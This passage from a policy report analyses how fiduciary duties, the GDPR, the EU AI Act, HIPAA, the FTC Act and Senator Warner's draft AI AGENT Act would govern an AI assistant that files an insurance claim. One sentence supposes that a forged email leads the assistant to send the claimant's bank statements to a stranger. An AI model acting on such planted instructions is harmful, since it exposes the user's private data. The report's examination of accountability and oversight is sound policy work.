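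Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that hospitals and financial firms already manage this conflict, and that their duties to patients and clients sometimes override those to shareholders. This answers the legal half of the objection, because directors can't break a statute to serve shareholders. The commercial half is harder. Although a hospital can earn its income by treating patients well, a company that funds its assistant through advertising earns more when it uses what users reveal to it. A serious duty of loyalty would probably force such a company to change how it makes money. Khan and Pozen also worried that the fiduciary label could displace stronger measures, which is why *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* proposes its duties in addition to regulation and competition policy.

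Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* asks whose interests an agent should serve, since loyalty to one user can harm other people. Agency law partly answers this, because the duty of obedience covers only lawful instructions. An assistant that refused to change the date on the clinic's letter would not be disloyal. The question is harder if the insurer offers the assistant. Under the Stanford proposal, the insurer would then owe loyalty to a person whose claim it may want to settle for $1,200 instead of $1,840. The insurer could limit the assistant to filling in forms, or build one that openly represents the insurer rather than the customer.

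A duty is also hard to enforce if users can't see the breach. Genasci Smith and colleagues think private lawsuits would not be enough, because steering is invisible by design and usually does little harm to each person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns $2 per user by using diagnoses for advertising. If one user in 10,000 finds out and wins $1,000, the developer loses 10 cents per user on average and keeps the rest. But if a regulator can fine the company $1,000 for every affected user, misuse becomes unprofitable once the chance of detection exceeds 0.2%.

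They propose that developers and deployers report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, with shorter deadlines for worse cases. The incidents would include unauthorised actions and financial damage. In the Medicare portal case, a rule like this could have made OpenAI warn the Australian agency sooner, but it could not have made OpenAI discover the access sooner.

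### European law on data and logs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the broadest existing rule against reusing the claimant's letters. Under Article 5, a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later process it in ways incompatible with those purposes. Under Article 9, the company usually also needs explicit consent or another listed justification to process health data. Using the surgeon's letter to choose advertisements would be hard to defend without explicit consent.

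The company that decides why and how to process the data is the controller, and a company that processes it on the controller's behalf is a processor. If an insurer licenses the assistant and offers it to customers, the insurer will normally be the controller and the developer its processor. Article 28 of the GDPR allows the developer to use the data only on the insurer's documented instructions and requires it to allow the insurer to audit it. If the developer offers the assistant directly to claimants, the developer is the controller for most of what it does. No client company has a right to audit it in that case, but a data-protection authority can demand access to its records and premises. Fines for breaching the basic principles can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

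Article 32 requires both kinds of company to protect data with measures that suit the risk. For an agent that reads medical letters, a regulator could reasonably expect access checks and logs, but the article doesn't prescribe external authorisation or separation of duties. Article 30 requires records of the types of processing, such as "handling insurance claims", but not of each time someone opens a letter.

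The EU AI Act is more specific about logs, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Providers must build these systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

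Annex III covers AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance. It doesn't list a consumer's assistant that files a claim, so the logging duty would probably not apply to the claimant's assistant even after those dates. Genasci Smith and colleagues criticise regulating by categories more generally, because an agent can do harm outside the ones lawmakers chose in advance, for instance by favouring a product that pays its operator a commission.

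The Act contains one clear case of separation of duties. At least two people must normally confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. No similar rule covers an agent disclosing medical records.

### American health-privacy and consumer law

In the United States, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) comes closest to requiring the controls in this report's insurance example. It requires clinics and health insurers to let only people and software with access rights use electronic health records. They must also record and examine activity in the systems that hold these records, and regularly review audit logs and similar reports. The rule doesn't require an outside party to make the access decision or keep a copy of the log.

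HIPAA also binds "business associates", companies that handle records for a clinic or insurer. It generally doesn't cover an app that a patient chooses for themselves. The clinic must record when an employee opens the surgeon's letter in its own system, but once the claimant's assistant has fetched a copy, HIPAA usually imposes no such duty on the assistant's developer. If the insurer provides the assistant, the developer will normally be a business associate and have the same duty as the clinic.

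The FTC can act against many companies that HIPAA doesn't cover, because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. If the developer promises not to use medical letters for advertising and then uses them that way, the FTC can treat the broken promise as deception. If the developer made no promise, the FTC can argue that the practice is unfair, but it then has to show substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh.

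So far, the FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned false advertising. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite its 2024 action against DoNotPay, which had exaggerated what its "AI lawyer" could do. They see more promising precedents in cases about manipulative design and excessive data collection by phone apps. The FTC's endorsement guidelines also call for disclosing connections that could affect a recommendation's credibility, but how the FTC will apply them to AI agents is still unclear.

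Section 5 of the FTC Act doesn't require a developer to install an external access check, divide duties or keep an audit trail. The FTC can impose security measures and independent assessments on a company in a settlement, but usually only after something has gone wrong. It also generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 alone.

### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

A US bill that has not become law would create a duty of loyalty for agents. Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. It then went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026).

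The discussion draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026) would give users of large online platforms (those with more than 50 million US customers) the right to choose an agent to act for them. The agent's provider would have to register with the FTC, which could remove it for breaking the rules. The introduced bill has the same basic structure, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

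The draft forbids an agent to use or keep data for advertising, profiling, sale or any other secondary commercial purpose, even if the user consents. This is stricter than the Stanford proposal and removes the incentive to hide an advertising clause on a consent screen. An agent also may not pass its authority to another company's agent unless the user specifically allows it and the other agent accepts the same duties.

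Some of the draft's wording is weaker. It places the duties on the agent, which is software, and requires the agent's provider to take "reasonable measures" to ensure that it complies. The agent's violations count against the provider for enforcement only if they form a "pattern or practice". The draft also prohibits conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent", its term for the software, at the user's expense. Read literally, this would not cover a referral fee, which goes to the provider. Other clauses might still prohibit the fee, since the agent must not act against the user's reasonable expectations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads the duties as effectively falling on providers too, but clearer wording would remove the doubt.

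Outside the developer, the draft relies mainly on the platform to control an agent's access. An agent's requests must be verifiable, the user must have an easy way to withdraw its access, and the platform may refuse the agent once the user has done so. The claimant's mail provider could then block the assistant without relying on the developer to delete its tokens. This protection might not extend to an agent that controls the claimant's browser and appears to the platform as the user. Davis Wright Tremaine says the bill doesn't address that arrangement.

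The agent must also keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request. These records would include the assistant's email to the insurer, but not necessarily an engineer opening the surgeon's letter, because that isn't an action on the user's behalf. The draft doesn't require the provider to give anyone else a copy of the records or their hashes. It directs NIST to identify or develop standards for auditable records and revocable access. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that providers wouldn't have to use these standards, and suggest making compliance a condition of registration.

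Independent bodies could certify agents, and the FTC would presume that a certified agent complied unless someone showed otherwise. The FTC couldn't recognise a certifier that depended on a single agent provider or platform for most of its revenue. A certifier could still qualify if five developers each supplied a fifth of its income, and all five might prefer lenient standards.

Goodman warns that it is technically very hard to keep an agent faithful and to verify that it has stayed faithful. Even a well-meaning provider may not fully control what its agent does. The bill also doesn't settle who pays for a mistake. If a forged email leads the assistant to send the claimant's bank statements to a stranger, Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis suggests that the claimant, the developer and the platform could all dispute responsibility.

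The draft would make fines much easier to impose than they are under Section 5 alone. It treats a violation as a breach of an FTC rule, which allows fines for a first offence. It also counts each affected user as a separate violation, so a developer that used a million users' diagnoses would face a million violations.

### The insurance claim under these laws

The table compares what each law requires, with the AI AGENT Act in its draft form.

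| Law | Whom it binds | External authorisation | Separation of duties | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Controllers and processors | Not specified; security must suit the risk | Not specified | General records of processing |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 at the earliest | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | No | Two people for remote biometric matches | Automatic event logs, kept at least six months |
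| HIPAA Security Rule | Clinics, health insurers and their business associates | Access limits, which the organisation may run itself | Not specified | Activity records and regular reviews |
| FTC Act, Section 5 | Most companies | No general rule | No general rule | No general rule |
| AI AGENT Act, not yet law | Agents, their providers and large platforms | Delegation that platforms can verify and users can withdraw | Independence rules for certifiers, but none for individual actions | Real-time records of the agent's actions |

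Suppose the developer offers the assistant directly to the claimant and uses the diagnosis to choose advertisements. In the EU, the developer would probably breach the GDPR unless the claimant had given valid, explicit consent. In the United States, the claimant would mainly depend on the FTC and the developer's promises. Under the AI AGENT Act, consent would not be a defence if the assistant counted as an agent for a large platform. The assistant would probably count as one if it searched the claimant's mail at one of the largest providers, even though the clinic is far too small to be a platform.

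If the insurer offers the assistant, HIPAA's rules on access and logs protect a US claimant. But HIPAA doesn't require the insurer to put the claimant's interests first. The insurer may use the surgeon's letter to decide that the policy doesn't cover the whole operation, and the log would record this as ordinary claims handling.
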